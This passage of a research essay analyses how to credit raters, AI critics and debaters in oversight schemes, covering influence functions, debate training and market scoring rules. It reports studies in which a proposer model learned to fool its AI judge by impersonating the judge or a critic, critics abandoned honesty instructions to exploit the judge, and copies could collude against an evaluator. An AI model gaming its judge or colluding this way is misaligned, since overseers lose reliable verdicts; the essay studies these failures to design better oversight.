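The length results come from a validation set in which the shorter response always won. When Min and colleagues instead used a validation set of comparisons where the longer response won, the chance of ranking a reversed label above an untouched one fell from 80% to 20%. This change almost exactly reversed the ranking of the same labels, so those that had looked most harmful now looked most helpful.

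A rater's pay could therefore change sign depending on which validation set the designer chooses. The set's size matters much less, since about 50 comparisons were enough to detect either bias. Its source matters more than its size, because the figure fell to 62% with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, even though the shorter response still always won. A designer should draw the validation set from the same kind of work that the raters do and settle its contents before seeing anyone's credit.

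Labelers can also learn from an expert's validation set. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both see the same human ratings of each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weigh them differently. Alice puts the most weight on correctness and counts verbosity slightly against a response. One version of Bob gives complexity and verbosity nearly three times as much weight as correctness.

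The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated each label's influence on the loss over Alice's comparisons. They split Bob's labels into a helpful half and a harmful half, and a standard classifier found the weights that best separated the two. Bob then adopted those weights. His agreement with Alice, averaged over five versions of Bob, rose 15.8 points from 73%. Two methods based on distance from Alice's examples reduced his agreement with her.

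But the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so most of the improvement in Bob's labels made little difference to the model trained on them. Bob was also an idealized learner who revised his labeling by fitting a classifier to 8,218 scores. As the researchers acknowledge, real people wouldn't learn this way, and real experts and novices would disagree about the ratings themselves.

Even with a suitable validation set, the labels with the most helpful influence may not be the best labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained two small language models on 5,000 comparisons with DPO and divided the comparisons into thirds by influence. They continued training on each third separately. The least helpful third worsened performance on new comparisons, as expected. The middle third improved it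 steadily. With the most helpful third, the loss on new comparisons fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle third is the most valuable, because a validation set is an imperfect sample of what people want. Paying in proportion to influence would pay the most for labels that fit the validation set's quirks.

They also found that a comparison could help one model and harm another, so a rater's credit may change when the company switches models, even if the rater's work stays the same. Calculating influence was slow even at this scale. For a model with one billion parameters, 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours, although the researchers had simplified the calculation by leaving out the Hessian. A substitute that only compares losses and scores took five minutes and picked out roughly 70–77% of the same comparisons.

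### Removing all of a rater's labels

Neither study credits a whole rater. The obvious way to do so is to add up the influences of the rater's labels and reverse the sign, which estimates the rater's leave-one-out credit with validation loss as the score. This estimate assumes a small change in weight, which is reasonable for one label among 15,000 but may not be for all of a rater's labels.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran the most relevant test with real workers in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used MNLI, one of the datasets on which Kohli tested AI judges. Its 392,702 training examples came from 380 workers, who wrote the second sentence of each pair. They estimated each worker's effect by summing the influences of that worker's examples, then measured the actual effect by retraining a simple model without those examples. The rank correlation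 between the two was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the type of text in the test set. Workers who improved the model on some types of text tended to make it worse on others, which is another instance of the validation-set problem. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence.

The correlation was higher still, from 0.89 to 0.99, for groups that the researchers constructed from five other datasets, even when a group made up a quarter of the data. The estimated sizes of the effects were much less reliable and usually too small. Influence can therefore rank workers fairly well in simple models, but it does not give amounts that a designer could pay out.

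In one of those datasets, 28 hand-made rules labelled sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. A rule's influence depended on how many sentences it labelled, not on how often it was right. This was partly because each rule could give only one answer, so a rule that applied to many sentences shifted the balance between yes and no.

The estimates are too small because H includes the labels that the designer is removing. While a rater's labels are in the data, they help to hold the parameters in place, and taking them all out leaves the parameters freer to move than H implies. Koh and colleagues give a formula for the case where the removed labels are k identical copies. The effect is approximately

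summed influence / (1 − k × h),

where h is the share of the total curvature, in the direction that matters, that each copy supplies. If h is 0.05, removing one copy has about 1.05 times the estimated effect, removing ten has twice the estimated effect, and removing eighteen has ten times.

The gap is widest when few other labels bear on the same question, so influence most underestimates raters like C, who cover questions that nobody else does. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the estimate had the wrong sign, as it does for A.

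Recalculating the curvature without the rater's labels, a method known as a Newton step, gave much more accurate estimates in Koh and colleagues' tests. However, it requires a new matrix inverse for every rater. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) added a second-order term for the group, which improved the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removal in linear models.

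*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) presents a correction that needs less computation. It divides each label's influence by 1 − h before adding the influences up, which takes little extra computation in simple models. On five datasets of images, emails and sounds, with 0.1% to 5% of the examples removed, the corrected sums closely matched retraining, while ordinary influence underestimated the effect. But the correction treats each label separately, so for the ten identical copies it would raise the estimate by only 5%, when the true effect is double the original estimate. It should work best for raters whose labels have little in common with one another.

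The number of parameters also affects how ordinary influence compares with a Newton step. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, on randomly generated data. When a model has many more parameters than removed labels, the error of ordinary influence is larger than that of a Newton step by a factor of roughly the square root of the ratio of parameters to removed labels. With 100 times as many parameters as removed labels, the error is about ten times as large. The result covers only models with far more data than parameters, so it does not apply to Min and colleagues' reward model, which had 42 million adjustable parameters and 15,000 labels.

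Large neural networks also violate the formula's assumptions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and that H may have no inverse. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence in neural networks often poorly matches the effect of retraining without an example. It is much closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model while penalising large changes to its parameters and predictions. That may be enough to find mislabelled examples, but it is not what leave-one-out credit measures. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

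The failure seems to come largely from the approximations. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They then removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. For Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, the exact influences predicted the new losses with a rank correlation of 0.97, while two leading approximations did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for the exact influences and about 0.25 for the approximations.

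For each quantity the designer wants to explain, the exact method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Total validation loss is a single quantity, so one such calculation would score every label and hence every rater. Leave-one-out credit for 380 raters would take 381 training runs.

However, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random examples rather than one person's work, and their predictions became less accurate as they removed more, up to 20% of the data. In a panel of nine equally busy raters, each supplies 11% of the data. Retraining without each rater in turn takes only ten runs and measures the effect directly, so a small panel has little reason to estimate it.

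## Rewarding AI critics and debaters who work through a judge

A rater's mark or label goes directly into the panel's result, so the designer can recalculate the result without it. A critic's comments affect the result only if a judge acts on them or the author of the answer uses them to revise it. To credit the critic, the designer has to find out what the judge or author would have done without the comments.

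### Running the judgment again

For a critic who advises a judge, the marginal contribution on one item is

credit of critic = P(judge is right with the critic) − P(judge is right in a rerun without the critic).

These are probabilities because an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same material. Suppose the designer asks the judge eight times in each condition, and the judge is right six times with the critic and four times without. The critic's estimated credit is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.23, so the designer has to average over many items.

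Deleting the critic's speech from a finished transcript takes less computation than rerunning the exchange, but it can mismeasure the critic's contribution. Suppose the critic objects that step 3 of a proof divides by zero, and the proposer replies that step 3 is safe because x is never zero. If the designer deletes only the objection, the judge still reads the reply, learns that someone doubted step 3, and checks it. The critic then appears to have contributed almost nothing. A proper rerun keeps everything before the critic's first speech and regenerates everything after it, as Yang and colleagues proposed for teams of agents.

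A rerun of this kind still misses the critic's effect on the proposer's initial answer. A proposer who expects criticism may write a more careful answer, and that answer appears in both versions because it comes before the critic's first speech. To measure this effect, the designer would need a new answer from a proposer who expects no critic. If the proposer became careful by training against a critic, the designer would need to train another proposer without one.

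### Critics who advise a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared judges with and without a critic. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, the stronger model also played a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued alone. The judge always saw the whole problem and the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

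The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". A verdict's F1 score is high only if the judge is usually right when it gives that verdict and gives it in most of the cases that deserve it, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see whether it had checked the answer itself.

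| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer: consultancy | Judge checked the answer: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

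The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

So the critic's accuracy relative to the judge's predicted its contribution here, provided the judge checked the critic's claims. In a panel that averages marks, by contrast, an accurate rater who repeats everyone else's errors adds little. A mean gives each rater a fixed weight, but a judge can drop its own view and adopt the critic's. In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. A designer who fully trusted those critics could have used their verdicts directly and done about as well, so the reason to include a judge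 is that a critic may not be trustworthy.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking also disappeared in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In a June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) instead describes the pattern as a minimum level of capability that the judge must reach. On either account, a designer should test the critic and the judge on labelled items before paying for critiques.

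The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers; how often they rejected right ones hardly changed. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, a second consultant did not close the gap, which suggests the benefit came from criticism, not just from more text.

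### Critics who help an author revise

Other critics send their comments to the author of an answer, who then revises it. The obvious reward is the improvement over the first draft. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*. The author model wrote five revisions of its draft for each critique, and the critic's reward was the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the revision to the draft, with ties counting as half.

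The flaw is that the author might have improved the draft unaided. When Yu and colleagues asked author models to revise their own drafts with no critic, the revisions scored 72.6% against the drafts. With five untrained critics, the scores ranged from 63.6% to 75.8%, and three of the five did worse than no critic. A designer who compared revisions only with first drafts would have rewarded all five for an improvement. After training, the critics reached 78.8% to 84.3%, so they added about 6 to 12 points to what the author models achieved alone.

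This flaw matters less for training. The training method compared four critiques of the same draft, so subtracting the score of the author's unaided revision would change all four scores equally and leave the comparison the same, as it did when Feng and colleagues trained Qwen. But the designer needs the unaided revision to decide what a critic is worth, or whether to use one at all.

In August 2026, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards for training critics. Both the critic and the author started as Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, assigned the rewards:

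- **Critique quality:** the larger model rated the critique without seeing the revision.
- **Gain over the first draft:** it compared the revision with the draft without seeing the critique, and gave 1 for better, 0.5 for equal and 0 for worse.
- **Joint score:** it read everything and gave a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique identified a real weakness, the author followed it, and that aspect of the text improved.

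The researchers then tested the critics on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. They also had the author revise with no critique, with generic advice, and with critiques of other texts. The first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback to the author | Gain over first draft | Gain over unaided revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Joint-score critic's comments on another text | 0.55 | −0.42 |
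| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Critic trained on gain over first draft | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Critic trained on joint score | 2.78 | 1.81 |

How useful the critics appear depends on the baseline. The joint-score critic appears about twice as useful as the untrained critic when measured from the first draft, but it is three and a half times as useful when measured from the unaided revision. Comments on the wrong text appear to help by 0.55 points when measured from the first draft, although the author would have done better revising without them.

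The joint score probably worked better than the gain over the first draft partly because it made finer distinctions. Suppose 80% of revisions beat the draft regardless of the critique. All four critiques of a draft would then earn the full reward 41% of the time, and the critic would learn nothing from those drafts. But a finer scale can't be the only reason, because the critique-quality reward also used ten-point ratings and did worst of the three.

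The joint score also doesn't compare the revision with what the author would have written without the critic. A critic can therefore get full marks for pointing out a mistake that the author was about to fix, because the comment was valid, the author followed it and the text improved. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues made the comparison with unaided revisions only when they tested the finished critics.

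They also used each critic's revisions to train the author. The author scored 75.18 with the critique-quality critic, 75.63 with the critic trained on gain and 75.96 with the joint-score critic. These differences are small, and the reported margins of about 0.1 come from repeated outputs of the same trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. Alternating between training the critic and the author raised the score to 76.72.

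### Better-rated critiques

A critique can earn a high rating without helping its reader much. In a separate test of untrained models, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues replaced small critics with larger ones but kept the same author model. The judge rated the larger critic's comments higher in all five comparisons, by an average of 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, but the revisions improved by only 0.09 points more. Using a larger author model with the same critique raised the improvement by 0.39 points. The researchers conclude that larger critics add little. This may slightly understate their value, since 0.09 points is nearly as much as the small author model gained by revising unaided.

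A better-rated critique can fail, as happened with one martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the author did most of this. The larger critic's comments got a higher rating, 9.00 against 8.33, but they called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue, and the author adopted only scattered pieces. The author scored 3.50 for following the larger critic's advice and 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

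A critic's contribution therefore depends on the author model it works with, much as a rater's depends on the rest of the panel. The researchers trained three critics, each for a different author model, and used each one to improve Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, while the critics trained for two smaller models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points.

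The same gap appears when the critic's accuracy is easy to check. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained a critic to imitate a stronger model's critiques of mathematics solutions, then tested it on problems from a 2025 competition. Its accuracy in judging solutions rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of right answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often found the error without saying anything that would help the author fix it.

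Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from their rewards. Rewarding only correct judgments raised the accuracy of revised answers to 18.5%. In a second stage, they added a reward based on the share of revisions that were right after the critic had correctly rejected a wrong solution, and accuracy reached 21.2%. Some of that increase may come from the additional training. With a stronger model, the second stage added 1.2 points on the 2025 competition but lost 0.7 on the 2024 one. Still, it makes sense to train a critic to judge correctly before training it to be useful, because a critic that can't recognize a mistake can hardly help correct it.

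### Subtracting the generators' accuracy

In July 2026, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, tried to reward critics specifically for correcting other models. Three small models, the generators, each answer a mathematics problem. Three critics read those answers and give their own, and the system's accuracy is the critics' average accuracy. Apart from a small bonus for brevity, a critic's training signal is

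2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (share of generators who were right).

If all three generators are wrong, a critic gets 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all three are right, it gets 0 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. The average reward over many problems measures how much more accurate the critic is than the generators, so a critic that copies a random generator gets an average reward of zero.

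But the subtraction doesn't change which answer is best. Pulici and colleagues calculate the generators' accuracy before they train the critics, so it stays fixed for each problem, and a right answer always earns 2 more than a wrong one. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting a fixed amount from every reward on a problem also leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. It can change the emphasis, though. The critic learns from its successes on problems the generators failed and from its mistakes on problems they solved. The formula also leaves out the usual division by the spread of the rewards, which changes how much each problem counts in training.

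The system averaged 41.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies of the same model in the same roles. With critics trained without the subtraction, it averaged 41.1%. The 0.8-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 1.8, so the subtraction may have added nothing.

As further evidence, the researchers report that their critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of problems, the highest rate of any model they tested. But another model reached 19.3% without this training. The rate also depends on how many errors the generators leave to correct. DeepScaleR, the most accurate system in the study, had the lowest rate, 16.9%.

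The formula also uses the wrong baseline for setting rewards. If three independent generators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, their majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time. A critic that only repeats the majority answer would appear to add 9.6 percentage points. The designer should subtract the accuracy of whatever the system would do without critics, which here would be a majority vote.

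### Paying debaters to win

Most debate training uses a constant-sum reward, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. If a share r of the judge's votes accept the answer, the proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. An alternative is to pay the critic for the change in the share of correct votes. Three examples with eight votes show the difference:

| Case | Votes to accept, without critic | Votes to accept, with critic | Critic's pay for winning | Change in share of correct votes |
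|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, critic exposes it | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Right answer, critic attacks it | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Right answer, critic confirms it | 6 | 8 | 0 | +0.25 |

Under the constant-sum reward, critics get a reward for misleading the judge about right answers and get none for an honest endorsement. Its great advantage is that it needs no reference labels, whereas the designer must know which answers are right to calculate the last column.

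In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the constant-sum reward at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on each answer and received no further training. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained a proposer without a critic, using the same judge's votes.

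Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts stayed much more closely correlated with the truth. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without one and training on the true answers.

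The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a designer without reference labels can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch training the proposer. Slower learning could have delayed some of the deception, although it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic followed its reward instead of its instructions. It was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. Proposers prompted to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instructions, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because longer ones let the critic exploit the judge.

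Kenton and colleagues also tried training the critic in two ways, using the true answers and keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned well when it was rewarded for classifying the solution correctly itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the slow improvement was because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

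Noise alone could be a serious obstacle. Suppose a better critique raises the judge's chance of being right from 60% to 70%. The designer would need about 180 votes on each critique for that difference to equal two standard errors, but this experiment used eight. A reward for the critic's own accuracy doesn't have this noise, which is another reason to train a critic first for accuracy, as Tang and colleagues did, and then for its effect on others.

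Other experiments with rewards for winning have had mixed results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) improved a judge's accuracy on reading questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but the judge couldn't see the text and relied on the debaters to quote it. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* that proposers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues say a key difference from their own experiment is that the starting model had already nearly mastered the task.

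Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate With Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated several speeches and kept the best instead of training the models. They found that optimizing the critic as well as the proposer gave no measurable benefit over using a fixed critic. In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. A likely reason is that a proposer in long training has time to learn to beat a fixed critic, while choosing the best of a few speeches puts much less pressure on the critic.

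The number of speeches may matter for similar reasons. Rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests or to Google DeepMind's training with the standard judge. But when the DeepMind researchers weakened that judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, a rebuttal from the proposer made the judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy more stable.

### Paying for the score after minus the score before

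When the designer does have reference labels, there is a way to pay each speaker without running the debate again. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, keeps a current joint forecast that each participant may change. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives

score of the new forecast − score of the previous forecast.

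If the underlying scoring rule is proper, this payment is proper too, because participants can't change the score of the previous forecast. The payments add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the designer never pays twice for the same information. In a debate, the designer can ask the judge for a probability before the first speech and after each one. A debate with four speeches then needs five judgments but no extra speeches.

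Pay depends on the order of speaking, a weakness shared with Srinivasan and colleagues' market. If the default error for the three numerical raters is 4 and the joint forecast is the mean of the marks so far, the payments in the order A, B, C are 3 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.361 to C. In the order C, B, A, they are 2.5 to C, 0.875 to B and 0.036 to A. Both sets add up to 3.411, but A earns over 80 times as much for speaking first as for speaking last.

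Raters with the same information therefore have a reason to rush, while raters with complementary information have a reason to wait. In the earlier example of a patient with four equally likely diseases, if three specialists each rule out a different wrong disease, the probability of the right one rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 1. Under logarithmic scoring, the first, second and third specialists earn 0.29, 0.41 and 0.69 respectively, so each would prefer to speak last.

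If the overseers work separately, the designer can collect all their reports and then choose a random order for calculating pay. Each overseer's expected payment is then their Shapley value, which is the average of what they add to the judgment over all possible orders. This method doesn't work for debaters because their speeches respond to one another.

The rule can also reward the wrong debater. Suppose a critic asks a good question that doesn't itself change the judge's mind, and the proposer's reply exposes a mistake. The judge's forecast improves after the reply, so the proposer gets the reward. If the reward were instead based on a comparison with a full rerun without the critic, the critic would get credit, because the proposer wouldn't have given that reply without the question.

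Participants who make the forecast worse owe money, which is awkward when they are human raters. Wang and Pfeiffer describe how markets avoid this by having participants buy securities in advance, each of which pays 1 if a particular outcome occurs. Under logarithmic scoring, someone who raises the forecast probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 70% pays 0.51 for securities that return 0.85 if it is correct and nothing if it isn't. The profit of 0.34 or loss of 0.51 is the same as under the scoring rule, but the buyer has already paid any loss.

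Another problem arises when the verdict determines whether anyone learns the truth. If experts audit only the answers that the panel accepts, a critic who gets a bad answer rejected is never rewarded for it. Decision markets have the same problem, because people use forecasts to choose an action and then see only that action's outcome. The standard solution there is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide the payments by the chosen action's chance. Similarly, a designer who audits a random 5% of rejected answers should multiply the rewards for those audited by 20. The average reward is then correct, but individual rewards vary widely.

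### Markets for arguments

Several researchers have proposed similar markets for work that nobody can grade, using a person's later judgment in place of a known outcome. Evan Hubinger proposed one, AI safety via market making, in 2020. In April 2026, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extended it from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision. Copies of one AI model take turns giving an evaluator information, and after each message the evaluator records what they would now choose. Each copy's reward is the value of the choice after its message, minus the value of the choice before it and the cost of the message. The evaluator estimates both values only after seeing all the messages.

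The number of speakers must not be fixed in advance. The rewards are not constant-sum, so a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total reward. The possibility that another copy will expose them is meant to prevent this. The process ends only when the next copy expects to gain nothing by speaking.

The same paper applies the idea to buying information. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but a seller won't show it before being paid. In an earlier design, an AI agent reads the information and decides whether to buy it. But the agent may lack the context to judge what it reads, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let it buy more information about what is on offer, then information about that, and so on for several levels.

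The agent has to keep what it learns while deciding which facts to buy. Suppose a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. To help judge those facts, a third offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this last fact only to decide which of the others to buy and then discards it, the buyer will choose rice. An agent that keeps it can recommend boiled legumes, the best choice. The researchers prove that, for an ideally rational buyer, their procedure does at least as well on average as any other that uses only purchased information. They have built a working server but have not trained a model with either mechanism.

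Their analysis of the oversight mechanism also shows a limit of rewarding marginal contributions. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable message that no later copy would gain by undermining, and the others stay silent. The silent copies get no reward, even though their presence gives the first copy more reason to be honest. Similarly, a critic who has trained a proposer not to cheat may find little left to criticize, and a rerun without that critic's comments would show almost no contribution.

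## How overseers can game contribution rewards

Once credit determines pay, overseers will look for ways to raise their credit. Leave-one-out credit limits what they can do. An overseer's credit is the panel's score minus the score it would have had without them. If overseers work separately, none of them can change the score being subtracted from their own credit, so each has the same reasons to work, guess or lie as if they were paid the panel's whole score.

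Paying A, B and C the numerical panel's whole value of 1.411 each would cost 4.233. The subtraction in leave-one-out credit reduces the cost to 0.433 and still rewards each of them just as much for improving their own marks.

Economists have studied such payments since the 1970s. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) asked how the head of an organization can get accurate information from managers who know more than the head does. One answer is to pay each manager a share of the organization's total payoff, plus or minus a fixed sum. The fixed sum doesn't affect behaviour, so the head can use it to keep costs down. Edward Clarke's version (1971) subtracts what everyone else would have achieved without the person, much as leave-one-out credit does. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the general principle of charging people for the harm their choices do to everyone else, or paying them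 for the benefit.

In Groves's model, honesty is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by being the only one to lie, but several people might gain by lying together. The equilibrium also requires the head to make the best decision that honest messages allow. A panel that takes a simple mean often doesn't make that decision, which gives overseers a reason to exaggerate.

### Helping colleagues can cost money

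The argument also fails when an overseer can affect what the others report. Suppose C warns A and B about the misleading source behind their shared error. Without the shared error, A and B each have an error variance of 0.1, and the panel's squared error falls from 0.589 to 0.189. But A and B alone would now have an error of only 0.05, so including C's noisy mark raises the panel's error. C's credit drops from 0.361 to −0.139, and C would have earned more by keeping quiet. A full rerun without C, in which nobody warns A and B, would give C a credit of 0.950 − 0.189 = 0.761.

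Even overseers who never communicate gain from one another's failures. If carelessness raises C's error variance from 1.5 to 2, A's credit rises from 0.036 to 0.106, because A's report now adds more to the joint judgment. If A were paid the panel's whole score instead, C's carelessness would lower A's pay. Both payments reward A for reporting well, but only the panel's score rewards A for helping C.

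### Exaggerated reports

Suppose nine overseers report probabilities that average 0.2. A tenth overseer has seen their reports, knows something they missed, and believes the probability is 0.7. The aggregator averages the reports, and the designer scores the average by squared error.

| Tenth overseer's report | Panel's mean | Expected squared error, if the true probability is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
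| none | 0.20 | 0.4600 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.4125 |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.3864 |

Honestly reporting 0.7 earns the tenth overseer an expected credit of 0.0475, while claiming certainty by reporting 1.0 earns 0.0736. The overseer would have to report 5.2 to bring the panel's mean to 0.7, so 1.0, the highest possible report, is the best choice. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but here it is applied to the panel's mean, so it rewards the overseer for moving the mean toward 0.7 even when that requires a dishonest report.

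If the tenth overseer is right, the exaggeration helps the panel, but it still makes the individual reports harder to use. The designer can no longer tell a belief of 0.7 from certainty, check whether the overseer is overconfident, or safely feed the reports to a different aggregator.

If every overseer exaggerates, the effect on the joint judgment depends on whether their evidence is independent. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and each of ten overseers has independent evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Honest overseers report 0.7 or 0.3, and the mean of their reports has an average squared error of 0.180. If they all round their reports to 1 or 0, the error falls to 0.111. The honest mean is too cautious. When seven of the ten favour yes, it is only 0.58, although their combined evidence justifies 0.97.

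Suppose all ten overseers have read the same evidence and put the probability at 0.7, but each wrongly expects the other nine to report 0.2 on average. Each then reports 1.0 to make up for the low reports they expect, and the expected squared error of the joint judgment rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

People find this kind of guessing difficult. In *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006) had participants act as managers of two divisions competing for a limited resource, which headquarters split according to the productivity each manager reported. When pay depended on the firm's actual profit, each manager did best by exaggerating as much as they expected the other to, since equal exaggeration left the split unchanged. Without communication, participants reached an equilibrium in only 30% of cases. Anonymous messages before each decision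 raised this to 75%.

A designer can remove the motive to exaggerate by switching the aggregator to the median. With an odd number of overseers, misreporting can't bring the median closer to an overseer's belief than honest reporting would. In the example with ten overseers, if the other nine all report less than 0.7, reports of 0.7 and 1.0 produce the same median. But the median gives little weight to a lone overseer who has found something important.

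If the overseers' evidence is independent and yes and no are initially equally likely, the designer can combine their reports by multiplying the odds. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 then combine to 0.5, which is the correct probability. If the first overseer reports 0.9 instead of 0.7, the result rises to 0.79 and the expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.34. Overseers do best by reporting honestly because the aggregator already makes the best use of honest reports, as Groves's condition requires. However, multiplying the odds would count A's and B's shared evidence twice.

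A market scoring rule lets each overseer replace the joint forecast instead of averaging into it. The tenth overseer would do best to move it from 0.2 to 0.7, for an expected gain of 0.25. This works for someone who reports once and can afford the possible loss. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) proves that with three or more possible answers, no smooth scoring rule always leads people with limited money to move the forecast straight towards what they believe. The paper's alternative requires participants to deposit their budget in advance and limits how far they can move the forecast.

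The designer could also keep averaging the reports but penalize overseers for errors in their own. If the tenth overseer's own squared error counts as much as the panel's, that overseer's best report falls from 1.0 to 0.74. But one person has little effect on the average of ten reports, so the designer may need to scale up contribution pay for it to influence overseers. If the panel's error counts ten times as much as the overseer's own, the best report is 1.0 again.

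### Copies and split identities

Shapley values give people a reason to submit the same opinion several times. Suppose two people have the one piece of information that supplies all of a panel's value, and one submits k copies of it while the other submits one. The first of the k + 1 reports in a random order gets all the credit, so the copier receives k/(k + 1) of the total. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data who each receive half the revenue. If one of them adds a single copy, that seller's share rises to two-thirds. Buyers pay no more, so the gain comes entirely from the other seller.

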